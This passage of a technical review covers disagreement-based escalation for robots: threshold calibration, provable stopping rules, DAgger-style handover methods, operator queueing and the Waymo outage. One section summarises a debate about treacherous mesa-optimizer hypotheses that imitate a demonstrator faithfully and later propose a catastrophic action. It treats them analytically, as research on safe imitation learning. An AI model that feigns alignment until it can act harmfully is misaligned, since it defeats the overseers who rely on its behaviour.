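| Threshold percentile | All altered scenes | Altered starting position | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 80.2% | 61.0% | 86.2% |
| 85th | 83.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
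| 90th | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 95th | 84.6% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| 99th | 83.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |

The lowest threshold was best when the robot started in an unusual position, probably because early corrections helped. With sensor noise, the same threshold made the robot perform worse than it did without an alarm. No single threshold was best for both problems, and a robot can't always predict which one it will face.

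### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold applies only to the pair of policies it was calibrated for. Retraining either policy can change the disagreement scores, for example by making that policy sharper, even if the robot behaves just as well. Chen and colleagues therefore calibrated a new threshold for each policy. Calibration may need only a few runs, since the distribution of scores from five training runs was similar to that from the full training set. However, five runs are enough only for a threshold set at a percentile of scores from individual decisions. If the threshold must limit the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a run, five runs cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 6.

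A change of setting can have the same effect without retraining. Römer and colleagues calibrated the alarm for their simulated household tasks in ordinary scenes. In altered scenes, its false-alarm rate averaged more than three times the target and ranged from 23% when the objects were in new places to 46% when the camera had moved. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can also invalidate the threshold.

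*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports more encouraging results. Successful runs scored about the same on tasks left out of calibration as on those included, which suggests that the thresholds would carry over to new tasks. But those scores came from a monitor trained to recognise signs of failure, whereas disagreement between policies tends to rise in unfamiliar scenes even when the robot can handle them. A company should therefore not assume that a disagreement threshold set in one town will work in the next.

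A stale threshold that produces too few calls is more dangerous than one that produces too many, because people notice the excess. Unfamiliar situations don't always raise the score. Gaus and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise human activities from video, then tested it on activities left out of its training. It assigned an average probability of 0.74 to its top answer for these, compared with 0.66 for familiar activities. A threshold on this confidence would have let more of the unfamiliar cases through.

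Recalibration can also go wrong if a company uses only runs that finished without a call. The alarm has already removed the runs with the highest scores, so the new threshold will be lower than the old one. Repeating this every month would lower the threshold further each time, and the robot would call more often even though nothing else had changed. Engineers can avoid this by including runs in which the operator found nothing wrong and let the robot continue.

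### Does the threshold matter more than the score?

Gaus and colleagues compared the effects of changing the threshold and changing the uncertainty score. They tested seven scores on classifiers that recognised activities from sensor recordings. Four used one network's output probabilities, two used repeated passes with random parts of the network switched off, and one used the combined output of three networks. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that the system acted equally often with each score.

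On a set of videos where the classifier was right 63.5% of the time, each of the seven scores led to the same decision as the simplest one, the entropy of one network's output, in at least 97.8% of cases. Changing the threshold had a much larger effect. When the system acted only on the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%.

The researchers then translated the predicted activities into left, straight and right movements for a simulated robot in a narrow passage. As they raised the threshold so that the robot acted more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35% and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When they fixed the share of autonomous decisions at about 40%, the four scores they compared led to very similar collision rates. The translation from activities to movements was arbitrary, so the simulation shows how errors turn into collisions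 but is weak evidence about real navigation.

These results are a good reason to choose the threshold carefully, but the effect of changing the threshold isn't directly comparable to the effect of improving the score. Changing the threshold can reduce mistakes only by adding calls to the operator. To reach an error rate of 19.9%, the system had to give up 90% of its decisions. A better score would reduce mistakes without adding calls, so even a small improvement could be valuable.

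The scores are not interchangeable either. Römer and colleagues calibrated every method in the same way, yet on the robot arm, velocity-field disagreement clearly beat the spread of one policy's samples. A score based on the consistency of successive movements did even worse, with a balanced accuracy of 43%. If a score ranks failures no better than chance, no threshold will make it a useful alarm. None of the seven scores compared the actions of two separately trained policies, and the one based on three networks used their combined uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty.

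Gaus and colleagues trained weaker classifiers on less data and found that uncertainty no longer ranked errors reliably once accuracy fell below about 33%, 58% and 70% on the three datasets. Engineers therefore have to find this limit for each task before they tune a threshold. Collisions and costs also rose substantially when the simulated robot's fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting safely, whichever score had triggered it.

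## Stopping rules with proved guarantees

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. Under stricter assumptions, limits on both can be proved. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) require a stopping rule to be both complete and sound. A rule is complete if the robot rarely stops in the conditions it was trained for. It is sound if, in new conditions, the robot does little worse than the human expert until it stops. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because the robot can satisfy soundness by never moving or completeness by never stopping.

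### Acting only when every candidate agrees

Under the strictest stopping rule, the robot acts only when every policy in the version space (all policies that match every demonstration) chooses the same action. In the gap example, the robot would call the operator at any width between 60 and 90 cm. If the expert's policy is in the version space, the robot can't make a mistake, because any unanimous action is also the expert's.

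In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a theory of learners that must either answer accurately or output "I don't know." They designed the theory for settings where a learner's actions affect which examples it receives next, as a robot's do.

A learner that calls the operator whenever its candidate policies disagree can make many calls. Suppose one of N candidates is right and the operator gives the correct action on each call. Each call eliminates at least one candidate, so there can be up to N − 1 calls. A learner that follows the majority instead makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. With a million candidates, the limits are 999,999 calls for the first learner and 19 mistakes for the second.

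The standard theory also covers only learners that can represent their environment without error, as Szita and Szepesvári (2011) point out in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, where they study a relaxed version. But a class of policies can also be too flexible. For almost any new doorway, a very flexible class contains a policy that matches all the demonstrations but does something odd there, so the robot would hardly ever move.

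### A small set of validators

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses only a few members of the version space. For policies that always choose one definite action, it works as follows.

1. Collect demonstrations from the familiar setting, including the expert's actions.
2. Collect recordings of the same expert in the new setting. These need to show only the situations, not the actions.
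3. Choose any policy in the version space as the base policy, which will control the robot.
4. Use the recordings from the new setting to choose a small set of other policies from the version space, called validators.
5. Run the base policy and stop as soon as any validator would act differently.

The recordings in step 2 are often easy to get. Goel and colleagues give the example of public dashcam footage, which shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. A delivery company might have similar videos of couriers in a new town. The videos show which unfamiliar situations occur there, so the algorithm can choose validators that disagree with the base policy in those situations.

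A single competing policy, used as a validator, does not reliably detect all the bad runs. Suppose the new town has plastic curtains and glass doors, the demonstrations contained neither, and the base policy drives on at both. One policy in the version space stops only at curtains and another stops only at glass doors. The expert might agree with either, and each misses the dangers that the other would catch.

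Each added validator adds false alarms, but the demonstrations limit how many. A policy that departs from the expert in 1% of familiar runs matches all 1,000 demonstrations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If a class contained a million such policies, the expected number left in the version space would be about 43 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.002 after 2,000. The remaining policies therefore rarely cause a stop in familiar conditions, as long as there are few validators.

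### Why about 1/ρ validators are enough

The algorithm doesn't know the expert's policy in the new setting, so the validators have to work no matter which policy in the version space is the expert's. The proof treats this as a game in which a challenger picks a policy and an opponent picks K validators. The challenger wins a recorded run if the challenger's policy departs from the base policy before any validator does.

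Suppose the opponent knows how likely the challenger is to pick each policy, and uses those probabilities to draw all K validators independently. The challenger's policy and the validators are then K + 1 draws from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probabilities. Each is therefore equally likely to be the first to depart from the base policy, and the challenger's is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

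This works only if the opponent knows the challenger's probabilities. But the minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, implies that if the opponent can hold each known strategy to 1/(K + 1), then a single random way of choosing validators holds every strategy to that limit. Using K = 1/ρ validators, rounded up, is enough to keep the rate of late stops below ρ. With 20 validators, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8% of recorded runs on average. The limit doesn't depend on the length of a run or the number of policies in the class.

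With one validator, as in a system of two policies, the same argument guarantees only that the alarm comes too late in at most half of the runs. Even this guarantee requires the validator to be chosen in the way the proof describes.

The limit applies to the average over random sets of validators, so a particular set may exceed it. The algorithm therefore draws several sets and combines them. If the average late-stop rate is at most 5%, at least half of the sets have a rate of at most 10%. The combined set stops at least as early as each set in it, so its rate exceeds 10% only if the rate of every set does. With seven draws, the probability of that is less than 1%.

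### How many recordings the theorem requires

Let m be the number of demonstrations, n the number of recordings from the new setting and |Π| the number of policies in the class. Let η be the late-stop rate that the engineer will tolerate, δ the probability that the guarantee fails and k the number of sets drawn. Leaving out a small term for inexact computation, the theorem gives

stopping rate in familiar conditions ≤ 2Z/m

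extra cost in new conditions ≤ C × [η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n],

where C is the highest possible cost of a run and Z = (k × 2/η + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ), with 2/η rounded up.

For a million policies, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm uses seven sets of 20 validators, and Z is about 1,950. Limiting stops in the familiar setting to 5% of runs takes about 78,000 demonstrations. With about 78,000 recordings from the new setting as well, the extra cost before stopping is at most 25% of the maximum.

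A class of a million policies is tiny. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, which raises the requirement to about 63 billion demonstrations. Real behaviour may be far better than the bound, but no company can rely on this theorem for a network of that size.

With the best choice of η, both limits are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so halving them takes four times as many. The length of a run affects the number of recordings required only if it raises the maximum cost or if the policy uses separate weights for each step. Applying an earlier method for single decisions at every step would multiply the number required by the square of the run length, which is 40,000 for a run of 200 decisions.

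The theorem doesn't limit how often the robot stops in the new setting. If everything there is unfamiliar, it may stop on every run.

### Policies that differ slightly at every step

Policies that choose actions at random may differ a little at every step without any one difference being alarming. For these, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance between each validator and the base policy over the whole run, and stops when any total exceeds a budget θ:

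Σ [1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a))] > θ

The outer sum is over the steps so far, and the inner sum is over the actions. The three pairs of policies compared earlier would use up a budget of 0.1 at very different rates if the difference within each pair stayed the same at every step.

| | Squared Hellinger distance per step | Robot stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Mild difference | 0.006 | Step 18 |
| Rare action | 0.019 | Step 6 |
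| Opposed | 0.79 | Step 1 |

For deterministic policies, the squared distance is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise, so any budget below 1 gives the original rule. The budget never refills during a run, so harmless differences can use it up on a long route past many flowerpots.

This version needs more data. Halving the guaranteed limits can take 32 times as many demonstrations and 16 times as many recordings from the new setting. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since Goel and colleagues prove that even for a single decision the number of demonstrations must grow with the cube of the required precision. They also know of no efficient way to choose this version's validators.

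The soundness requirement so far covers only costs before the stop. A robot that rolled into the road and stopped in front of a lorry could therefore meet it, because the collision would come after the stop. Goel and colleagues also prove a limit that counts every cost until the end of the run, for a system in which the expert takes over at the stop. This setup is much closer to escalation, although it assumes that the expert takes over instantly.

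### When the expert is outside the class

A network can rarely represent a real expert's policy exactly. Let Δ be the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once during a run, in whichever setting this is more likely. For deterministic policies, a modified SeqRejectron has limits that grow roughly with √Δ. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as Δ grows, but even a small error rate per step can make it very weak. For example, if the best policy matches the expert at 99.9% of steps and its errors are independent, it departs at least once in about 18% of 200-step runs, and √0.18 is about 0.42.

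Goel and colleagues tested the Hellinger version on a simulated lunar lander, using 30 demonstrations of windless landings and 30 unlabelled recordings of landings with wind and a stronger initial push. They replaced the game with a simpler procedure that sampled a pool of policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations, then picked the three that disagreed most with the base policy on the windy recordings. Over 20 trials, as the budget rose, handovers in windless conditions quickly fell to almost none, while handovers in wind fell much more slowly. Adding validators made the rule more sensitive, but the effect soon levelled off.

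An engineer could use the theorem's idea by training several candidates for the second policy and keeping the one that disagrees most with the primary policy on recordings from the new town. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, and 30 demonstrations are far too few for its bounds to be informative.

### Asking where the leading hypotheses differ

SeqRejectron is fixed before the robot starts work, whereas *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that never stops learning and can ask the demonstrator at any moment. Its theory doesn't require recordings from the new setting or an environment that resets after a mistake, which earlier theories of imitation had assumed.

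The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and a prior weight for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It makes each decision in three steps.

1. Rank the hypotheses by weight and keep those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of themselves and all those ranked above them.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these leading hypotheses assigns to it.
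3. Choose an action with these probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

For example, with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, the learner keeps the first two hypotheses and drops the third, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the sum of the first three weights. If the two hypotheses assign probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) to three actions, the lower probabilities for each action are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. These add up to 0.90, so the learner asks with probability 0.10.

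With two hypotheses, the learner asks with probability equal to the total variation distance between them. If each hypothesis goes left or right of a flowerpot with equal probability, the learner never asks. It needs no threshold on disagreement, and it still asks occasionally when the differences are small.

The rule is safe if the true demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses. If the demonstrator would never swerve into the road, the lowest probability of swerving among those hypotheses is zero, so the learner never swerves. More generally, if the learner asks with probability θ at a given step, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

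Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner had about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. They ran 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, with a request in about 12,300 of the steps. The learner asked the agent 487 times per simulation on average, or on about 4% of requests, and no client left. At one point, the leading hypotheses assigned one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the learner used the lowest.

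### The query bound and the prior

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true demonstrator. The main bound on questions is

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The cubed probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner must ask questions less often over time, but it need not stop asking. If the probability θₜ fell as 1/√t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the learner would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

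The true demonstrator stays among the leading hypotheses with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight. For a 99% guarantee, α must be a hundredth of w. Because α depends on w, the query bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes the bound 16 times as large.

Even for the travel agent, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all hypotheses start with equal weight, although a sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The simulation's results were far better than the theorem guarantees.

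Another theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. This bound is also very loose. With ten actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound for a single decision is above 1 unless the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵⁹⁰⁰, so in practice it covers only things that the demonstrator would essentially never do.

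Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. The hypotheses must include the true demonstrator, which they call infeasible in many contexts. Choosing α also requires estimating w, and they can offer no general method for doing so.

### The debate about treacherous hypotheses

Cohen presented the result in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the aim it was trained for. The post concerns mesa-optimizers, parts of a learned system that plan towards goals of their own. A hypothesis containing one might predict the demonstrator correctly for years, then propose a harmful action when that served the mesa-optimizer's goal. Asking for help whenever plausible hypotheses disagree would limit the damage, because the true hypothesis would then disagree.

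One commenter objected that this could take far too many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 dangerous decisions. At nearly every decision, only one false hypothesis disagrees with the true one, but at one unknown decision all 999 false hypotheses propose the same catastrophe. The learner has to ask every time, because the one hypothesis that disagrees with the rest might be the true one. The number of questions therefore grows with 1/w, and the commenter thought that w for a human demonstrator was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

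This objection doesn't depend on hidden goals. Ordinary hypotheses that each make one mistake in a different place would require just as many questions.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be that high, and added that the proved bound was worse. But Cohen thought the example was unrealistic, because most false hypotheses would fail early. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining weight, the true hypothesis's share doubles each time. Eventually only hypotheses that can predict the demonstrator remain, and the true hypothesis's weight depends on how it compares with the treacherous ones. This is a good reply to the example, but with a prior of 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, one doubling per answer would still take 10¹⁴ answers, so each of the demonstrator's actions would have to eliminate far more than half of the remaining weight to keep the number of questions manageable.

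Another commenter proposed dropping the requirement of unanimity. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses one of two actions, treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner acts if only one action has any support, or if one action's support exceeds the other's by more than ε, a lead that removing the treacherous hypotheses could not reverse. Otherwise it asks. While the total weight of the remaining hypotheses is much larger than ε, each answer eliminates about half of it. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. The learner asks roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 107, compared with up to 10,000 under the unanimity rule.

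The first commenter accepted this for demonstrators who don't act at random, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The two then disagreed about whether a better prior could keep the ratio small. The first feared that any flaw in the prior would let a treacherous hypothesis gain an advantage over the true one, while the other argued that most flaws would weaken both hypotheses about equally.

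They also discussed two practical problems without settling either. First, efficient learning methods tend to run one hypothesis at a time, so comparing many could multiply the computation needed. The proposer suggested training a population of networks from different random starts, or training a network to give the opposite answer and checking how much harder that is. Second, asking for help may not be safe if every system stops at once, as a fleet of delivery robots might on the first morning of snow.

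### Assumptions that two trained networks do not meet

An engineer who trains two networks and compares their actions has the same basic signal as these methods, but not their guarantees:

- **The demonstrator is among the candidates.** Nobody can check this for a neural network. The people who steered the robot may also have reacted to a voice or a smell, which its camera did not record.
- **The system considers every plausible policy.** Two training runs produce only two, and the procedure that produced them may have made both wrong in the same way.
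- **Somebody chose the validators for the new setting.** Ordinary training produces a second network without looking at recordings from that setting. For a doorway that nobody expected, there are no recordings.
- **The hypotheses have meaningful weights.** Training two networks does not show how plausible each one is, or how much weight belongs to policies that the engineer never trained.
- **There are enough demonstrations.** The proved bounds require billions for a network of modest size, while the delivery robot learned from a few thousand.
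- **The expert responds immediately and correctly.** Both theories count the demonstrator's action as right by definition, and neither includes the seconds in which a robot waits for an operator.

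## Handing control to the human operator

An operator has to notice a call, leave other work and understand the scene before helping. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls this delay the latency of a context switch, which is a change of control to or from the operator.

### While the machine waits

A delivery robot can wait on the path for the operator, and the customer gets the parcel a minute later. Hoque and colleagues explicitly assume that the task can pause like this. A car on a motorway must either warn its driver early enough that it can keep driving safely until the driver takes over, or find a safe place to stop by itself.

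*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* gives a rough measure of how long help takes. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked photographs of objects it had detected. When the robot called, they could place a waypoint on a map, and the robot walked there and resumed exploring. On average, the robot was making progress again 14.0 seconds after a simple alert for stalled or slow exploration and 11.0 seconds after an alert from a learned rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard deviations were 10 to 12 seconds, so an engineer who plans for the average will underestimate how long many calls take.

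In 11 seconds, a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s travels 11 m and a car at 30 m/s travels 330 m. The measured times include the robot's own recovery, and neither kind of alert used disagreement between policies. But an operator who responds to a disagreement alarm does much the same work.

Calls also have to be worth answering. In a ten-minute session, the learned rule called the operator 10.7 times on average and the simple rule 17.0 times. Only 63% of the learned rule's calls and 47% of the simple rule's led to an intervention followed by measurable progress. Participants still reported a lower workload with either kind of alert than with none, because they no longer had to watch the robot constantly. But as the policies improve and calls become rare, operators may lose track of what the robot is doing and be less prepared to respond.

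### What the operator sees

The operator's screen should suit the kind of help the robot needs. Placing a waypoint requires a map, while steering through a plastic curtain requires live video and controls. Zhang and Cho note that people cannot drive well if they only supply the correct steering angle while the machine keeps driving, because they get no feedback from their own actions. A robot that needs someone to steer should therefore hand over the controls.

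Showing the operator both proposed actions can save time. At the workshop, an operator who saw "drive forward" and "stop and put the parcel down" would know that the policies disagree about whether the robot can go through the curtain. The operator could then look at the curtain without first checking the path, the gate and the robot's battery.

The same display can mislead the operator by making the two proposals look like the only options. Suppose each policy is right 80% of the time, they err independently, and they never make the same mistake. They disagree in 36% of situations, and both are wrong in one-ninth of those. For example, a sign beside the curtain might direct deliveries to the back entrance, which neither policy proposed. An operator in a hurry could miss the sign and choose the more sensible of the two wrong actions. Labelling one proposal "primary" might also make it look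 more trustworthy than it is.

A cautious design would show the scene first, then the proposals, with "neither" as an equally prominent choice. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the software's list of possible outcomes includes "none of the above". If only that option remains, the robot asks a person to take over physically. The robot's questions work well for matters of preference, such as which of two bins a cup belongs in, but the study didn't test whether seeing two proposals changes an operator's judgement about safety.

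### Early handover rules

Many handover rules came from research on interactive training, in which a robot practises a task and learns from an expert's corrections. In DAgger, an early method, the expert gave the correct action at every step. Its successors let the robot work alone part of the time, so they needed rules for when the expert should take over.

SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method from 2016, hands over control when a classifier predicts that the robot's action is too far from the expert's. The limit was a gap of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, which marked about 22% of the initial training examples as unsafe. On simulated test tracks, a policy that drove poorly alone completed every lap with this rule. It gave up control 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. The expert was a program that knew the positions of nearby cars and took over instantly. In another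 run, the classifier predicted the gap one second ahead, with similar results. One second would be far too little warning for the people supervising the four-legged robot.

EnsembleDAgger added a condition on the spread of an ensemble's actions. The learner acts only if

‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the ensemble's mean action, a\* the expert's action, σ² the variance among the members, and τ and χ the two limits. Menda and colleagues showed why distance alone can be misleading in a test where the learner had to balance a pendulum. They set the limits so that each condition on its own let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The distance rule let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its action happened to match the expert's. The variance rule kept it close to situations it had learned from.

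In a simulated running task, the variance rule also trained a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. Both experts were again programs. The variance condition is the one that resembles disagreement-based escalation, because it can work without querying the expert. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that it treats familiar situations as safe. For example, a narrow gate beside a busy road may be familiar to every policy but still leave no room for error.

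### Returning control without switching back and forth

SafeDAgger uses the same limit for handing control to the expert and returning it to the robot. If the limit is 5° and the predicted gap between the expert's action and the robot's is 6°, 4°, 6° and 4° at successive steps, control switches at every step. LazyDAgger, introduced in 2021, returns control only when the gap falls below a lower limit, such as 1°. It also stops using the classifier once the expert is in control, because it can then measure the gap directly.

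Hoque and colleagues measure the operator's burden as

L × number of switches + number of operator actions,

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If L is 10, taking control ten times for two actions each costs 10 × 20 + 20 = 220. Taking it twice for ten actions each costs 10 × 4 + 20 = 60, although the operator performs 20 actions in both cases.

They tested the rule on a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with a person giving help through a point-and-click interface. In ten trials of each method:

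| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Changes of control | 53 | 21 |
| Operator actions | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed nine more operator actions than SafeDAgger but 32 fewer switches, so it burdened the operator less if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures came from reaching the limit of 15 actions per trial, because its short interventions made too little progress. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened when the robot did not call the operator but should have, a problem that longer handovers cannot fix. In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger cut switching by 46% to 79%, but trained policies acted as the supervisor.

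With two separately trained policies, the operator's actions provide a better test for returning control than the disagreement score alone. The system can wait until the primary policy's action would be close to the operator's and disagreement between the two policies is low.

### Setting limits from the operator's time

ThriftyDAgger starts from how often the operator is willing to help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, separate novelty from risk. Novelty is the variance among the actions of five policies, each trained on a resampled set of demonstrations. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task, with later success counting slightly less. The robot calls if

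novelty > δ or risk > β,

and takes control back only if

distance from the operator's action < δ′ and risk < β′.

If the engineer allows calls at 1% of steps, the software sets δ and β at the 99th percentiles of novelty and risk in the states the robot has visited. It sets β′ at the median risk, and δ′ at the average distance between the robot's actions and the operator's. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess a suitable variance. But the 1% applies to each trigger separately. In training on a task of placing a ring over a cylinder, novelty caused switches at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so the total was almost twice the nominal 1%.

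Risk matters because a familiar situation can still be difficult. The robot had seen many demonstrations of gripping the ring, but a small error could ruin the attempt. With a person available to help, the full method succeeded in all 20 test runs. A version without the risk trigger succeeded in 18, and one without the novelty trigger in 12. The larger drop without the novelty trigger suggests that disagreement contributed much of the benefit. However, the versions had also trained different policies, so the handover rule alone may not explain the difference.

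### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people aged 18 to 37 to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between calls, the participants played a card-matching game. A chime signaled them to switch to the screen of the robot that had called. If several robots needed help, they queued in the order they had called.

Each participant tried every method for 350 time steps, in random order. In one condition, participants watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, with no calls and no card game. The table gives averages per participant.

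| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Constant watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Operator actions | 234 | 220 | 179 | 198 |
| Rings placed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 | – |
| Mean robot idle time, in steps | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 | – |
| Time spent steering | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s | 533 s |

The robots placed 80% more rings with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, and the participants found 58% more pairs. SafeDAgger's frequent calls frustrated people, who felt that the robots kept calling them in very similar situations.

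People who watched constantly had no card game to distract them, yet their robots placed only 5.1 rings. They found tracking three robots cumbersome and reported more mental demand and frustration than with ThriftyDAgger. This is evidence against relying on operators to notice problems without an alarm. The sessions lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse attention becomes over a full shift.

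The timings also suggest how many robots one person could supervise. With ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 365 of about 625 seconds steering, or 58% of their time. At the same rate per robot, five robots would take up 97%, leaving almost no time for changing screens or working out what had gone wrong. A delivery company would need robots that call far less often than these did.

### Later comparisons

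A newer benchmark, YRC-Bench, tests whether a robot can learn when to hand over control before it has worked with the expert. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The experts were trained policies or hand-written programs. The score is the reward minus a fixed penalty for expert help, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

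No method was consistently best, and even the most successful ones came first in only three environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. The methods often performed much worse than an oracle, a handover policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. When Danesh and colleagues used the oracle's learning procedure to generate the candidate handover policies, performance improved substantially in 10 environments. Selecting better among the existing candidates helped much less.

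The main methods used either one policy's confidence or a check for unusual inputs. None compared separately trained policies, so the benchmark doesn't show how well disagreement would have worked. It does give a reason to doubt that one threshold on one score is enough, since the oracle could learn more complicated rules. Its results are less informative about human operators, who need time to take over and may make mistakes that the simulated experts would not.

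*When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a February 2026 robot study, included ensemble disagreement as one of three ways to decide when a person should help. The researchers proposed an alternative based on the meaning of the task. The software sampled ten actions, predicted their results and described those results in words. A language model then judged which results matched the instruction. The next table gives the average share of each run's steps that required human help.

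| Task | Ensemble disagreement | Person watches and decides | Task meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into one of two bins | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Block into one of two holes | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Nut onto a peg, simulation | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.058 |

The demonstrations included both bins and both holes, so an ensemble could disagree about the direction even when either was acceptable, which is probably part of why it called the operator so often. The meaning-based rule saved effort, and its policy also had the highest success rate after retraining on the same number of corrected runs for each method.

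However, the study counted a clarifying question as a single step. In a run of 100 steps, one question adds 0.01 to the rate, but if reading and answering it takes as long as ten steps, it should add about 0.10. The ensemble's rate also depends on its threshold. The result supports checking whether a disagreement affects the outcome before calling the operator, but the exact ratio between the rates may not be reliable.

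### When many machines call at once

A threshold that works for one robot can overwhelm the operators of a fleet. Suppose one operator serves 100 delivery robots, each robot calls once an hour at random, and a call takes 30 seconds on average. The operator is busy 83% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that call lengths vary widely, gives an average wait of 2.5 minutes. Ten more robots would raise the wait to 5.5 minutes.

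Calls caused by missing knowledge arrive in clusters, because robots trained on the same data meet the same unfamiliar conditions at the same time. If all 100 robots call when snow begins to fall, the last waits about 50 minutes. A second operator would halve that wait but have little to do on ordinary days.

Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Its human "fleet response" agents respond to requests from the cars, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. The cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a sudden rise in requests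 created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The consequences were more serious than Waymo's account suggests. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At a city hearing the following March, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had for each car.

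This case illustrates operator load, but Waymo's account doesn't mention two policies or explain what triggers a car's request for help. A disagreement alarm would still have the same problem whenever one event made many machines uncertain.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to fix the problem by telling the cars about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it also described a system for handling the most urgent problems first. A delivery company could similarly let an operator answer a question about snow once for the whole fleet, and help a robot that is blocking a road before one that is waiting on a garden path.

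Raising the threshold during a rush is more dangerous, because it leaves the robots to act alone in the conditions where they are least reliable. Each call causes more delay when the queue is long, so the cost rule would favor fewer calls. But where waiting is safe, delivering a parcel late is usually better than letting a robot act without help.

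## When both policies agree and are wrong

The robot doesn't call the operator when both policies make the same mistake, so the operator can't correct it. Suppose the robot has two options at each doorway, driving on or stopping, and each policy picks the wrong one 5% of the time. If the policies err independently, both are wrong at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of doorways, and exactly one is wrong at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. If instead both are wrong at 3% of doorways, each is wrong alone at 2%, so they disagree at 4%.

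| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Policies differ and the robot calls | 9.5% | 4% |
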